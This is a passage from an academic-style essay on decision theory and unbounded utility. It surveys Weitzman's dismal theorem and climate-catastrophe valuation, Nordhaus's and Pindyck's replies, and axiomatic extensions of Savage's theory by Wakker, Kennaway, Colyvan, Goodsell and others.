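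If consumption can fall to zero and η is at least 1, that outcome is again infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that might end all consumption but could be deflected for ten trillion dollars. With η above 1, society should pay even if the probability of a collision is 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and thinks we should treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

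Excluding zero itself makes every outcome's utility finite, but some lotteries are still infinitely bad. Suppose utility is log c, and consumption is exp(−2^n) with probability 2^−n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is an even chance of keeping about 14% of present consumption, a one in four chance of keeping about 2%, and so on downwards. Each n contributes

2^−n × (−2^n) = −1

to the expected utility, which is therefore minus infinity. The agent would rather have any fixed level of consumption above zero than this lottery. It is the mirror image of what Russell and Isaacs find troubling about the St Petersburg game, which can't have the value of any possible outcome.

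Suppose that consumption can't fall below exp(−1024), which is exp(−2^10). The first ten terms still contribute −1 each. The later outcomes now all have a utility of −2^10 and a combined probability of 2^−10, so they add another −1, and the expected utility is −11. If the floor is exp(−2^20) instead, the expected utility is −21. A utility of −11 is equivalent to receiving about a 60,000th of present consumption for certain, and −21 to receiving less than a billionth. The two lotteries differ only in cases with a total probability of 1 in 1,024, and both floors are so low that nobody could distinguish them from zero. Assuming a worst outcome therefore gives the lottery a finite value, but that value depends on where we set the worst outcome.

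These floors are unrealistically low. With floors of a hundredth and a thousandth of present consumption, the expected utilities are about −3.2 and −3.7, equivalent to a sure 4.3% and 2.4% of present consumption, which is a fairly modest difference. But with η = 2, the same floors make the lottery equivalent to a sure 2.4% and 0.4%, so the position of the floor matters more when the agent is more risk-averse.

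### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that something like that lottery can arise in practice from ordinary uncertainty about climate change. He considered how much present consumption a society should give up for each small extra unit of guaranteed consumption about two centuries from now. Apart from discounting, this amount is the expected marginal utility of future consumption.

Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to present consumption, so that marginal utility is exp(−ηY). If Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected marginal utility is

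exp(−ημ + η²s²/2),

which is finite. But suppose that we don't know s and have to estimate it from n observations. Weitzman assumes that our initial beliefs about s are proportional to s^−k for some number k, so that very large values are unlikely but not impossible. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into Student's t. The probability density of a fall of size y in the logarithm then shrinks roughly like a power of y, while marginal utility grows like exp(ηy). The exponential always wins in the end, so the expected marginal utility is infinite for every finite n. (Weitzman credits John Geweke with the first example of this kind, from 2001.)

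The result holds for a wide class of distributions whose scale is unknown, not just the normal distribution, and for every utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number. The underlying claim is that we can't learn the probabilities of extreme disasters from a limited record that contains hardly any of them.

Weitzman thought climate change was such a case. Using 22 published studies and an estimate of further feedbacks, he put the chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming at about 5%, and more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and argued that such crudeness makes the tail of the distribution more important.

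Weitzman assumed a floor on consumption rather than concluding that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. Society dies if consumption falls below this floor, which he called D for "death". He set the floor using λ, the rate at which society would trade present consumption against a small risk of its own destruction. λ is like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation or even all life on Earth. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption, which is about a hundredth when λ = 100, the rough figure for a single life, and about a thousandth when λ = 1,000. Under what Weitzman named the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

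A simple case shows how much depends on λ. If we set the utility of death at 0, the utility of consumption c is 1 + λ − 1/c, and the present level has a utility of λ. Suppose society can pay a fraction w of its consumption to remove a probability q of destruction. It should be indifferent when

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ, which gives w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

If q is 0.005 and λ is 1,000, society should give up to 83% of its consumption, which is Weitzman's own figure. The share would be a third with λ = 100 and 98% with λ = 10,000. Weitzman thinks λ is presumably very large for civilisation as a whole, but admits that we have little idea how large. He defends his floor only as better than the alternatives.

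### Nordhaus's reply

In an early response, Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem requires limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. His 2010 paper explains this with a simpler model. Suppose that near zero the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so its expectation is finite only if η is less than k + 1. Expected utility itself is finite if η is less than k + 2. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough for an infinite result, because risk aversion also has to be high relative to k. With η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, expected utility is finite but expected marginal utility is not. (Nordhaus lists both as finite, but the second lies exactly on the boundary of his condition.)

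Nordhaus estimated the tail from falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found an exponent of about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking k = 3, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe. But he seems to have estimated the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is one higher than that of the density. The threshold would then be 3, or about 2.4 for the worst disasters. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, reports that researchers in macroeconomics and finance put η between 1.5 and 4, so Nordhaus's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Past wars and collapses in single countries may also be a poor guide to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

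A better objection is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't involve a choice between policies. If some asteroids are too big for any policy to stop, they lead to the same outcome whatever we do, and Nordhaus points out that they needn't affect our decision even if they make expected utility minus infinity. This follows from the sure-thing principle, but only if we compare the policies state by state. If we compare their expected utilities instead, both are minus infinity and the policies tie, as the infinite totals did in Savage's example.

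Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that infinity was never the main issue. Anyone can remove it by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail of the distribution, but the resulting finite willingness to pay depends on exactly how they do so. He added that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same kind of utility function, so if that function can't be trusted in extreme cases, neither can results that Nordhaus derived from it. He also argued that a limit on temperature doesn't help much, because we know so little about the harm that very high temperatures would do. I think Weitzman is right at least that a finite answer isn't necessarily reliable.

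### Limits on utility and on marginal utility

Pindyck thinks the mistake is in the utility function. Zero consumption usually means death, so marginal utility should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero. He suggests capping marginal utility at a level related to the value of a statistical life, or to a large multiple of it if future generations would be lost too.

In Pindyck's example, a warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. With η = 2, marginal utility is then (1 + T)². He compares a thin-tailed distribution of T with a fat-tailed one, each with about a 10% chance that T will exceed 4.5°C. Without a cap on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. If marginal utility stops rising at 6°C, Pindyck's formulas give about 11 for the thin tail and 9 for the fat one, so the thin-tailed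 distribution justifies more spending. If it stops at 15°C, the figures are 13 and 17, and at 100°C they are 13 and 63. A cap therefore makes expected marginal utility finite, but with a fat tail its value still depends on where the cap is.

Pindyck also points out that climate change isn't the only possible catastrophe. If there were twelve, and each on its own justified spending 10% of output, society would have to spend 120% of its output to prevent them all. Being willing to pay nearly everything to avoid one disaster makes even less sense when there are several.

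A cap on marginal utility is a stronger assumption than a floor on utility. If marginal utility never exceeds some number, utility can fall by only a finite amount as consumption falls to zero. But a floor on utility doesn't imply a cap on marginal utility. The square root of c never falls below 0, yet its marginal utility is infinite at zero, so Weitzman's theorem applies to it. An agent with this utility function would value the lottery over exp(−2^n) the same as a sure 4.8% of present consumption, even though expected marginal utility is infinite. The value per unit of guaranteed consumption grows without limit as the guaranteed amount approaches zero, but the total value of the guarantee stays finite.

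*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) surveys later work, including a related point Larry Karp made in 2009. If society can transfer some consumption to the future with certainty, future consumption has a lower limit and its marginal utility is finite. Karp showed that society would then never transfer more than half of its consumption. Cutting emissions isn't a guaranteed transfer, though, because it reduces damage by an uncertain amount and achieves nothing if civilisation collapses anyway.

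In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) prefer bounding utility to excluding fat-tailed lotteries, and propose several utility functions that are bounded both above and below. Any utility function with constant relative risk aversion η is unbounded in at least one direction, so they connect the two bounds to Arrow's earlier hypothesis that relative risk aversion increases with consumption.

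The function c/(1 + c) is a simple example. Its relative risk aversion is 2c/(1 + c), which rises from 0 towards 2. Arrow and Priebsch also show that marginal utility must be infinite at zero consumption if relative risk aversion is positive there. So marginal utility can be finite at zero only if relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. With c/(1 + c), someone living on a hundredth of present consumption would accept a gamble with equal chances of getting nothing and of slightly more than doubling their consumption. Few people would take that gamble if getting nothing meant death.

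Studies differ on how much the bounds matter in practice. According to Conte and Kelly, Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault found that society should pay 10% of its consumption each year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if the floor is a ten-millionth of that level. Christopher Costello and colleagues limited temperature instead and found that the limit mattered much less. Willingness to pay stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption when they raised the limit from 20°C to 50°C, but they assumed that 11°C of warming would destroy only a fifth of output. Antony Millner replaced the usual utility function with one that adds a constant to consumption, so that utility and marginal utility are finite at zero consumption. His results are fairly stable when the constant is above one, but empirical estimates of it range from far above one to below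 zero.

Conte and Kelly add that the exact willingness to pay may not matter for policy. In Nordhaus's climate model, eliminating carbon emissions costs about 7.4% of world output, so zero emissions is the recommendation whether people would pay 10% or an infinite amount. Moving the utility floor matters only if it changes which option is best.

### Could things always get worse?

Consumption has a natural minimum, so the only question is how bad that minimum is, but suffering doesn't seem to have a maximum. A century of agony for ten billion people would be worse if it lasted another day or had one more victim, and the same is true of any other candidate for the worst outcome. If the possible outcomes include every duration and every number of victims, none of them is the worst.

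One reply is that the universe may contain only enough matter and energy for a finite amount of suffering. But an agent who isn't certain of this can't exclude outcomes beyond the supposed limit just because they are improbable.

Utility can have a lower bound even if there is no worst outcome. For example, if utility is −n/(1 + n), where n is the number of victims, each additional victim makes the outcome worse, but utility never reaches −1. One objection is that the hundredth victim suffers just as much as the first, yet the first lowers utility 5,050 times as much. A defender can answer that the function describes an attitude to risk, not how bad each person's suffering is, since the agent always prefers fewer victims when outcomes are certain.

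That answer is less convincing when the number of victims is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that one person will suffer and an even chance that a hundred will. One precaution would spare the only victim in the first case, and another would spare one of the hundred in the second. Each has a one in two chance of sparing one person, but the agent values the first 5,050 times as much. Using −n/(N + n), with N equal to a trillion, shrinks this difference, because the first ten billion victims then count almost equally. But the importance of larger catastrophes now depends on N, which is as hard to determine as Weitzman's λ.

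Counting every victim and every year equally avoids this problem but leaves utility with no lower bound. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017) describes the corresponding condition for gains, which is roughly that for any modest sure gain and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make that probability of winning it preferable. For harms, the condition would be that any chance of torment, however small, is worse than a given certain harm if the torment is long enough. An agent who maximises expected utility and counts every year of pain equally should therefore accept one year of pain for certain to avoid a 1 in 10^20 chance of pain lasting more than 10^20 years.

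## Versions of Savage's theory that allow unbounded utility

An agent who counts every year of pain equally cannot rank every act and also satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates. Several theorists have looked for a small change to the theory that would accommodate such an agent. Some exclude certain acts from the theory or let the agent leave them unranked. Others keep those acts and give up either the sure-thing principle (P2) or P7, which concerns comparisons between one act and the individual outcomes of another.

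### Leaving some acts unranked

Wakker thinks Savage's main mistake was to require a ranking of every function from states to outcomes, and he proved a theorem that shows how much of the theory holds without this requirement. The agent ranks all simple acts and any other acts the theorist includes, provided the whole collection meets certain conditions. P1, P4 and P5 stay the same, while P2, P3 and P6 apply only to simple acts. Wakker replaces P7 with a condition that compares an act f with a simple act g on each of finitely many events that partition the states. If every outcome f can yield on each event is at least as good as g given that event, then f is at least as good as g overall. The same holds for "at most as good".

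Two new conditions deal with unbounded acts. The first is that every act in the collection is exactly as good as some simple act. The second, truncation-continuity, concerns altered versions of an act. Truncating f from above at an outcome c means replacing everything better than c with c itself, and truncating it from below means replacing everything worse than c with c. Truncation-continuity requires that:

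- if the agent prefers f to a simple act g, some truncation of f from above is still better than g;
- if the agent prefers a simple act g to f, some truncation of f from below is still worse than g.

An agent who meets all these conditions ranks the whole collection by expected utility. Every expectation is finite, and utility can be unbounded above and below.

Suppose, for example, that utility is linear in money and an investment pays a normally distributed sum with a mean of 100 ducats and a standard deviation of 10. The possible gains and losses have no limit, and Savage's theory rules out utility that is linear over all of them. In Wakker's theory the agent can value the investment at exactly 100 ducats, and so prefers it to 99.5 for sure. If we cap the payoff at 110 ducats, the mean falls to about 99.2, and the preference is reversed. With a cap of 120 the mean is about 99.9, and the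 preference survives. The agent also prefers the uncapped investment to 99.999 ducats for sure, and a cap of 135 is high enough to preserve that preference. Truncation-continuity requires only that each such preference survive under some cap.

The theorem also allows the squared-error penalty that made Savage reluctant to assume a bound. If a statistician's error has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the squared error has no upper limit, but its average is 100. The collection could consist of only the simple acts, this penalty and its truncations.

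The first of the new conditions excludes the St Petersburg game if utility is linear. The game is at least as good as each of its truncations, whose values grow without limit, so no simple act is as good as the game. The Pasadena game is harder to exclude, because an agent could consider it exactly as good as a sure gain of 0.69 units of utility. Truncation-continuity rules this out. That agent would prefer the game to a sure loss of 10, and would therefore have to prefer it even with the gains capped at some level. But capped gains have a finite expectation, while the expected losses are still infinite, so the capped game is worse than any sure loss.

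Fishburn's 1975 axiom for lotteries served a similar purpose by deleting the best outcomes and scaling up the remaining probabilities. According to Wakker, the simpler form of that axiom guarantees finite expectations only if probability is countably additive. Wakker's condition also works with the finitely additive probabilities of Savage's theory.

We can state Wakker's conditions, like Fishburn's, without knowing the agent's utilities. But whether a given collection of acts satisfies them depends on the agent, as it did for Fishburn's lotteries. Wakker doesn't say what an agent with linear utility should do when offered the St Petersburg game. He knows of no sensible complete ranking of such acts and leaves the question to future research.

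Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) tries to extend Savage's theory to the unbounded utility functions that people use in practice. It drops the requirement of a complete ordering, which Toulet calls too strong, so the agent needs a rule for which acts they can compare. Wakker reports that nobody has found a formal definition of "may be compared" that makes all of Toulet's propositions correct, and that it is unclear how to keep the preferences transitive in one of Toulet's examples.

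### Shrinking the supply of acts

Wakker's agent ranks every act in the collection, so we could equally say that Wakker shortened the list of acts and kept the demand for a complete ranking. Cassese traces the bound to a countable partition together with the full set of acts, and he shortens the list much further. His agent doesn't need to rank all simple acts. The list must contain two constant acts, one better than the other, and the acts we get from any listed act by substituting one of those two outcomes on certain events. However, Cassese starts with more than Savage did. He takes as given a numerical value V for each act and a utility for each outcome, and asks when the two fit together.

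His answer is a condition he calls coherence. Pick finitely many acts and give them positive weights that add up to at most one. The combination has a weighted total of utility in each state, and it also has a weighted total of V. If one combination yields at least as much utility as another in every state, coherence requires that its total of V be at least as high. Cassese proves that V and the utilities are coherent exactly when

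V(f) = (expected utility of f) + Φ(f)

for every act f, where Φ is zero for any act whose utility stays between two finite limits. Utility can be unbounded, yet every expectation turns out to be finite. Cassese doesn't have to assume this separately, because V(f) is a real number and an act with infinite expected utility would have to be worth more than any real number.

Cassese calls the extra term Φ a preference bubble. With such a bubble, a coherent agent with linear utility could value the lottery M, which pays n ducats with probability 2^−n, at three ducats instead of its average of two. Truncation-continuity and Fishburn's axiom both rule this out.

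Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, object to a different part of the set of acts Savage assumes, the constant acts. Suppose someone chooses to fly to a nearby city, but the flight is cancelled. In the state where the plane flies, the outcome is arriving by plane at a certain time. Savage's theory includes a constant act that yields this outcome in every state, even the one where no plane flies. The agent is required to rank this impossible act alongside everyday options.

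Gaifman and Liu require only two constant acts, one better than the other. They also drop Savage's requirement that the union of any infinite sequence of events be an event. They can then derive a probability, and a utility for every outcome that some act yields with positive probability, such that the agent ranks all simple acts (those with finitely many outcomes) by expected utility. Because the result covers only simple acts, it sets no limit on utility. The usual proof of the bound wouldn't work here either, because it compares an act with infinitely many outcomes to a constant act for every outcome, and the theory doesn't assume that all those constant acts exist.

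It is an open question whether the theorem extends to infinite acts. Gaifman and Liu regard the question as mainly of mathematical interest, because they think real decisions involve finitely many options and outcomes. But Savage had already pointed out that infinite sets often make a theory simpler, and that applies here too. For example, without infinite acts we cannot treat the return on an investment as normally distributed.

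#### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey removed acts from decision theory altogether. In the theory he built on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the agent ranks events, including events such as "I take the train". *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) describes a model of the theory as a probability measure together with a utility function that has a finite expectation. The value of an event is the expected utility given that the event occurs. If A and B are disjoint, it follows that

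U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

so an agent who prefers A to B ranks "A or B" strictly between them.

Suppose the possibilities are E₁, E₂, E₃, …, where E_n has probability 2^−n and utility n. Utility is unbounded, but its expectation over all the possibilities is 2. If the agent learns that E₁ hasn't occurred, the expectation rises to 3. No event of positive probability can have infinite value in this model, because any part of a convergent series of positive terms also has a finite sum. An infinite value would also contradict the theory. If A had infinite value and B a finite one, "A or B" would also have infinite value and would tie with A, when it should be worse.

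Richard Kennaway, in the discussion of his forum post *Utility need not be bounded*, explains why Savage's contradiction doesn't arise in Jeffrey's theory. Savage's theory lets us build a gamble by attaching any outcome to any event, whereas Jeffrey's allows only the gambles already present in the agent's picture of the world. We therefore can't attach a prize of 2^n to each E_n unless the agent already thinks the world works that way. However, Jeffrey's theory restricts which combinations of beliefs and utilities an agent can have. If utility is 2^n on E_n instead of n, the expectation is infinite and the theory doesn't cover the agent.

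Jeffrey defended that restriction by saying that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying about how much they can pay. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that the offer doesn't have to be honest. The agent only needs to think that the person might pay, and that the chance of payment doesn't shrink too quickly as the prize grows. For instance, let someone promise 4^n units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n, and let the chance that they keep the promise be 2^−n. Each toss then contributes

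2^−n × 2^−n × 4^n = 1

to the expected utility, and the total is infinite once more. Goodsell adds that if utility grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey needs that number to have a finite expectation whatever we do. This is a claim about the physical world, much like one about the total mass of gold in the universe, and it seems optimistic to derive it from decision theory.

Martin Smith and Frank Hong have tried to rule out infinite gambles by claiming that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that agents know an upper and a lower limit to what any option can yield. Perhaps we know, for example, that a fair coin will not land heads a hundred times in a row. Goodsell finds it implausible that ordinary knowledge has probability 1, because we know this about the coin better after seeing it land tails on the third toss.

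He also imagines a dart thrown at a board. Either the dart is certain to hit one of a finite set of points, which is hard to believe, or there are infinitely many separate regions that it has some chance of hitting. In the second case, we can attach a prize of utility 1/p to each region of probability p, and the expected utility is infinite. So of the two ingredients that Cassese identifies, the countable partition is very hard to deny. Someone who wants to block the proof by limiting which acts are available has to explain why nothing could attach such prizes to such events.

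### Ranking infinite acts without P2 or without P7

An agent who must rank acts of infinite expected utility has to give up P2 or P7. Kennaway gives up P2. His *Utility need not be bounded* presents axioms that yield probabilities and utilities by Savage's method. Any preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy Kennaway's, but Kennaway's also permit unbounded utility. He begins with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds others only as limits of these. Some of the limits have finite expected utility. Others, such as the St Petersburg game, have infinite expected utility, and he admits them as "second-class citizens". The theory excludes wilder games, such as a St Petersburg game in which every other payout is a loss. It does so without mentioning utility in the axioms, since utility is derived from the axioms.

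Kennaway compares this with how mathematicians define the area under a curve. They start with simple functions whose area is obvious, extend the definition by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no defined area. The sine function, for example, has an integral over every finite interval but none over the whole line, and mathematicians don't conclude from this that the real numbers must be bounded.

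All acts of infinite value tie in Kennaway's system. If we add one unit of utility to every payout of the St Petersburg game, the improved game ranks no higher than the original. The improved game is better in every state, which is about as good a reason for a preference as decision theory offers, but Kennaway accepts the tie. He calls the intuition in favour of the improved game untrustworthy, and says that P2 looks reasonable only until one thinks about infinite games. His agent resembles the one in Savage's example with non-negative outcomes, and has the same trouble with options that all carry a small chance of an infinite tail.

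#### Comparing acts by their differences

The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, from 2008, works like the criterion from the theory of economic growth that can break ties between infinite expectations. It averages the differences between the utilities of two acts in each state:

P(s₁)[u(f(s₁)) − u(g(s₁))] + P(s₂)[u(f(s₂)) − u(g(s₂))] + …

If the sum is positive, f is better. When both acts have finite expected utilities, this ranking matches the one given by expected utility. The improved St Petersburg game is now better than the original by exactly 1, because its utility is 1 higher in every state, and Altadena is better than Pasadena by 1 for the same reason. States in which the two acts agree add nothing to the sum, so P2 holds wherever the theory ranks the acts.

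P7 fails instead, because the original game is better than anything the improved game could yield, and P7 would therefore make the original at least as good as the improved one. Like the growth criterion, the theory also leaves acts unranked when their differences have no well-defined expectation. In 2014, Kenny Easwaran reached similar comparisons by taking dominance as the basic form of preference and adding conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between two acts. This let him compare some acts with infinite or undefined expectations without first proving a representation theorem.

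Goodsell thinks that proposals such as Colyvan's are probably true, but that they aren't the sort of thing a theory should assume at the outset. He would rather start from principles that look obvious and see what follows. His basic theory includes these:

- **Completeness.** Any two prospects are comparable.
- **The sure-thing principle**, in its standard form, for a finite number of cases.
- **Stochastic equivalence.** Two prospects that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good.
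- **Stochastic dominance.** A prospect that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance for some level, is better.

The theory ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Goodsell proves that it is consistent even if every real number is the utility of some outcome. So unbounded utility is compatible with a complete ranking of all prospects and with sure-thing reasoning over finitely many cases. But it requires giving up P7 and the extension of sure-thing reasoning to infinitely many cases. An agent may prefer f to g given each of infinitely many possibilities, one of which must be true, and still not prefer f overall.

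Goodsell shows that, despite its completeness, the theory doesn't imply that a prospect with unbounded prizes and a finite expected utility is worth that expectation. It therefore allows the lottery M to be worth something other than two ducats. He is reluctant to add expected utility as a principle, because the natural argument for it relies on the infinite sure-thing reasoning that he has rejected. He considers adding symmetry principles instead, such as the principle that if X is better than Y, then X is still better when all the utilities in both are doubled. These principles are consistent with the basic theory but don't follow from it, and they imply surprising exact values for particular games.

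His consistency proof also uses ultrafilters that mathematicians can prove to exist but can't explicitly describe. The proof shows that some complete ranking is possible, but it doesn't give the agent a method for finding one. An agent who had to choose between the Pasadena game and a St Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses would know that the correct ranking compares the two, but might not know which to choose.

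### Gambles with the same distribution

Comparing acts by their differences has a drawback that took longer to notice. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory to unbounded gambles. In that theory, an agent assigns each gamble a fair price, called its prevision, at which they would either buy or sell it. The prices are coherent if no finite set of such trades guarantees a loss of at least some fixed amount. If a gamble has an infinite prevision, the agent will buy it at any finite price. Seidenfeld and colleagues rank two gambles by the prevision of the difference between them.

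Toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of tosses. Then toss a second fair coin once. The table gives the payoffs, in units of utility, of three gambles on the two coins.

| Gamble | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2^n | 2^n |
| X₁ | 2^(n+1) | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 2^(n+1) |
| X₁ + X₂ − 2Z | 2 | 2 |

Z is a St Petersburg game that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. X₁ pays each amount with the same probability as Z. It pays 2 if the second coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the second coin lands heads and n is 1, which has probability 1/4, and so on. X₂ is the same gamble as X₁ with heads and tails swapped on the second coin.

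Anyone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities will be indifferent among all three. But X₁ and X₂ together always yield 2 more than two copies of Z. So the values of X₁ − Z and X₂ − Z must add up to 2, and they can't both be zero. At least one of X₁ and X₂ is therefore strictly better than Z, even though it offers the same prizes with the same probabilities.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove similar results for a family of St Petersburg games, and for any distribution with a tail at least as heavy as that of some geometric distribution (the kind that the number of coin tosses follows). They use only countably additive probabilities, so the results don't depend on de Finetti's more permissive view of probability. Colyvan's theory avoids the contradiction because it doesn't compare X₁ with Z, since the difference between them has an infinite expected gain when the second coin lands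 heads and an infinite expected loss when it lands tails. Anyone who does compare them, and who wants the values of differences to add up, has to accept the result.

A similar construction with finite prices shows that preference bubbles can force an agent to value gambles with the same distribution differently. Let X pay n, which makes it the lottery M. Let W₁ pay n + 1 if the second coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and let W₂ do the reverse. All three have the same distribution, and W₁ + W₂ − X is 2 in every state. If they all have the same value v, then v + v − v = 2, so v = 2, the ordinary expectation. An agent who values X at 3 can be coherent in de Finetti's sense, but cannot value all three gambles equally. Cassese's theorem allows this agent too, because the bubble can differ between acts with the same probabilities.

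Two further principles would each remove one difficulty and leave the other. The Archimedean condition excludes infinite previsions. Bubbles are excluded by a continuity principle, which requires the values of gambles approaching X from below to approach the value of X. Adopting both would remove both difficulties, but the Archimedean condition would then require utility to be bounded, since with unbounded utility we can turn any geometric distribution into a St Petersburg game. De Finetti rejected the continuity principle because it rules out probabilities that are only finitely additive. Seidenfeld and colleagues would like a theory between Savage's and de Finetti's, but they aren't satisfied with the one candidate they describe.

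Savage's argument for indifference between simple acts with the same probabilities relies on a finite series of swaps, but turning Z into X₁ would take infinitely many. Someone could therefore accept the verdict about X₁ and Z and still agree with Savage about every simple act. But they could not describe an infinite gamble by its prizes and probabilities alone, which is how economists describe investments and how the theory of lotteries describes every gamble.

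Goodsell examines this option in detail. Its central idea is that if X and Y are equally good, then gaining X and losing Y leaves the agent no better or worse off. A stronger form of the idea would unify much of decision theory, because it would imply several principles that he otherwise has to assume. He nonetheless concludes that stochastic equivalence is probably too much to give up. Keeping it forces him to say that X₁ is no better than Z overall, even though X₁ is better given every possible value of n. Whatever n is, X₁ gives an even chance of 2 or 2^(n+1), which averages 2^n + 1, while Z gives 2^n.

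### Accepting the bound or doubting the axioms

Kennaway's axioms grew out of an argument with Harry Altman, who writes on the same forum under the name Sniffnoy. Both accept Fishburn's proof, but Altman concludes that a rational agent's utility is bounded, while Kennaway concludes that something is wrong with Savage's axioms.

Altman holds that preferences come first and a utility function only represents them. On his view, if an agent's preferences meet basic consistency conditions, the function is bounded, and nobody has any reason to want an unbounded one beforehand. People who insist on unbounded utility usually have a moral theory in mind, such as one that adds up the welfare of everyone who might exist. But that theory extends our judgements about familiar cases to populations far beyond our experience, where Altman doesn't trust them. He has more confidence in short, simple consistency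 conditions, which he expects to hold everywhere. He also says that without P7, there is no guarantee that expected utility describes the agent's preferences among gambles with infinitely many outcomes. He concludes that we must choose between bounded utility and a theory that doesn't cover any such gambles.

Wakker's theorem allows a third possibility, in which an agent has unbounded utility and ranks infinite gambles by expected utility as long as their expectations are finite. Altman's better point is about the remaining gambles. Since a person who faces a choice has to do something, Altman asks what an AI with gaps in its preferences would do when it reached a gap. If it picked arbitrarily, he doesn't see how that would differ from indifference. The difference is that adding a ducat to one of two options settles the choice for an agent that is indifferent between them, but may not for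 an agent that cannot compare them.

Kennaway replied that an agent doesn't need preferences about things that can never happen, and that nobody could cover the payouts of a St Petersburg game. Altman answered that this is at best a fact about our universe, and that we might be wrong about it. Kennaway also pointed out that axioms can each look plausible and still be wrong together. Euclid's axioms seemed to describe physical space until physicists found a better geometry. Since other axioms permit unbounded utility, he argued, we can't cite Savage's as proof of a bound unless we have a separate reason to prefer them. Preferring them because they imply a bound would make the argument circular.

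That charge doesn't apply to Altman, who prefers Savage's axioms because he finds each of them compelling. A commenter on *Utility need not be bounded* raised a different objection. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions. The commenter thought Kennaway had excluded awkward games much as someone might claim to solve Arrow's problem by excluding awkward elections, even though some people give such games a small probability and have preferences about them. Kennaway replied that he excludes less than Savage does, because every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies his. His theory does cover more kinds of agent than Savage's, which allows only bounded utility, but it covers fewer acts, since Savage's covers them all.

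The theorem gives us a reason to doubt the axioms only if we have some independent reason to think that utility is unbounded. Goodsell gives one, which he takes from the philosopher Vann McGee. Let a world with a single happy person have a utility of 0, and let the same world with one extra chocolate bar for that person have a utility of 1. If happy lives can add only a limited amount of utility, then for some number n, a world with n happy people is within 0.01 of the limit. A fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the world will contain the single person, and if it lands tails, 100n babies will be born. An agent can either give the person the chocolate on heads but let all except n of the babies die painlessly on tails, or save every baby and provide no chocolate. The chocolate adds half a unit of expected utility and saving the other 99n lives adds at most 0.005, so the agent should choose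 the chocolate, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

Altman would presumably say that we shouldn't trust judgements about 100n babies when n is enormous. But P7 also extends our judgement beyond familiar cases. If the act g has only finitely many outcomes, anything P7 implies about f and g already follows from P1, P2 and P3. P7 adds something only when g has infinitely many outcomes, and none of us has ever knowingly chosen between acts like that.

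## Do unbounded preferences lead to inconsistent choices?

Someone who rejects P7 can say that nobody has reliable intuitions about acts with infinitely many outcomes. Russell and Isaacs' argument depends less on such intuitions. They describe a short series of choices in which an agent with unbounded utility is certain to waste money. Many decision theorists treat such losses as a sign of irrationality when the gambles are finite, and Russell and Isaacs see no reason to be more lenient with infinite ones.

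### A ticket without a fair price

Their agent, Lin, values money linearly, ranks simple gambles by their average payout and respects dominance. She can bid for a ticket to a St Petersburg game with payouts of $2, $4, $8 and so on. By the truncation argument, the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

That does not make the ticket worth an infinite amount, because it is certain to pay only a finite sum. Suppose Lin has something she values more than any finite sum, such as true love. Keeping it is better in every state than exchanging it for the ticket, so by dominance she should keep it. Anything she could give for the ticket is therefore worth either too little or too much.

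Adding more outcomes doesn't give the St Petersburg ticket an exact price. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six may also have no exact price, because no coin is worth a sixth of a dollar, but somebody could mint such a coin. With the ticket, any new outcome is either no better than some finite sum, and so worse than the ticket, or better than every finite sum, and so better than the ticket. Russell and Isaacs conclude that we cannot represent Lin's preferences by giving each gamble a utility, even if we allow infinite numbers.

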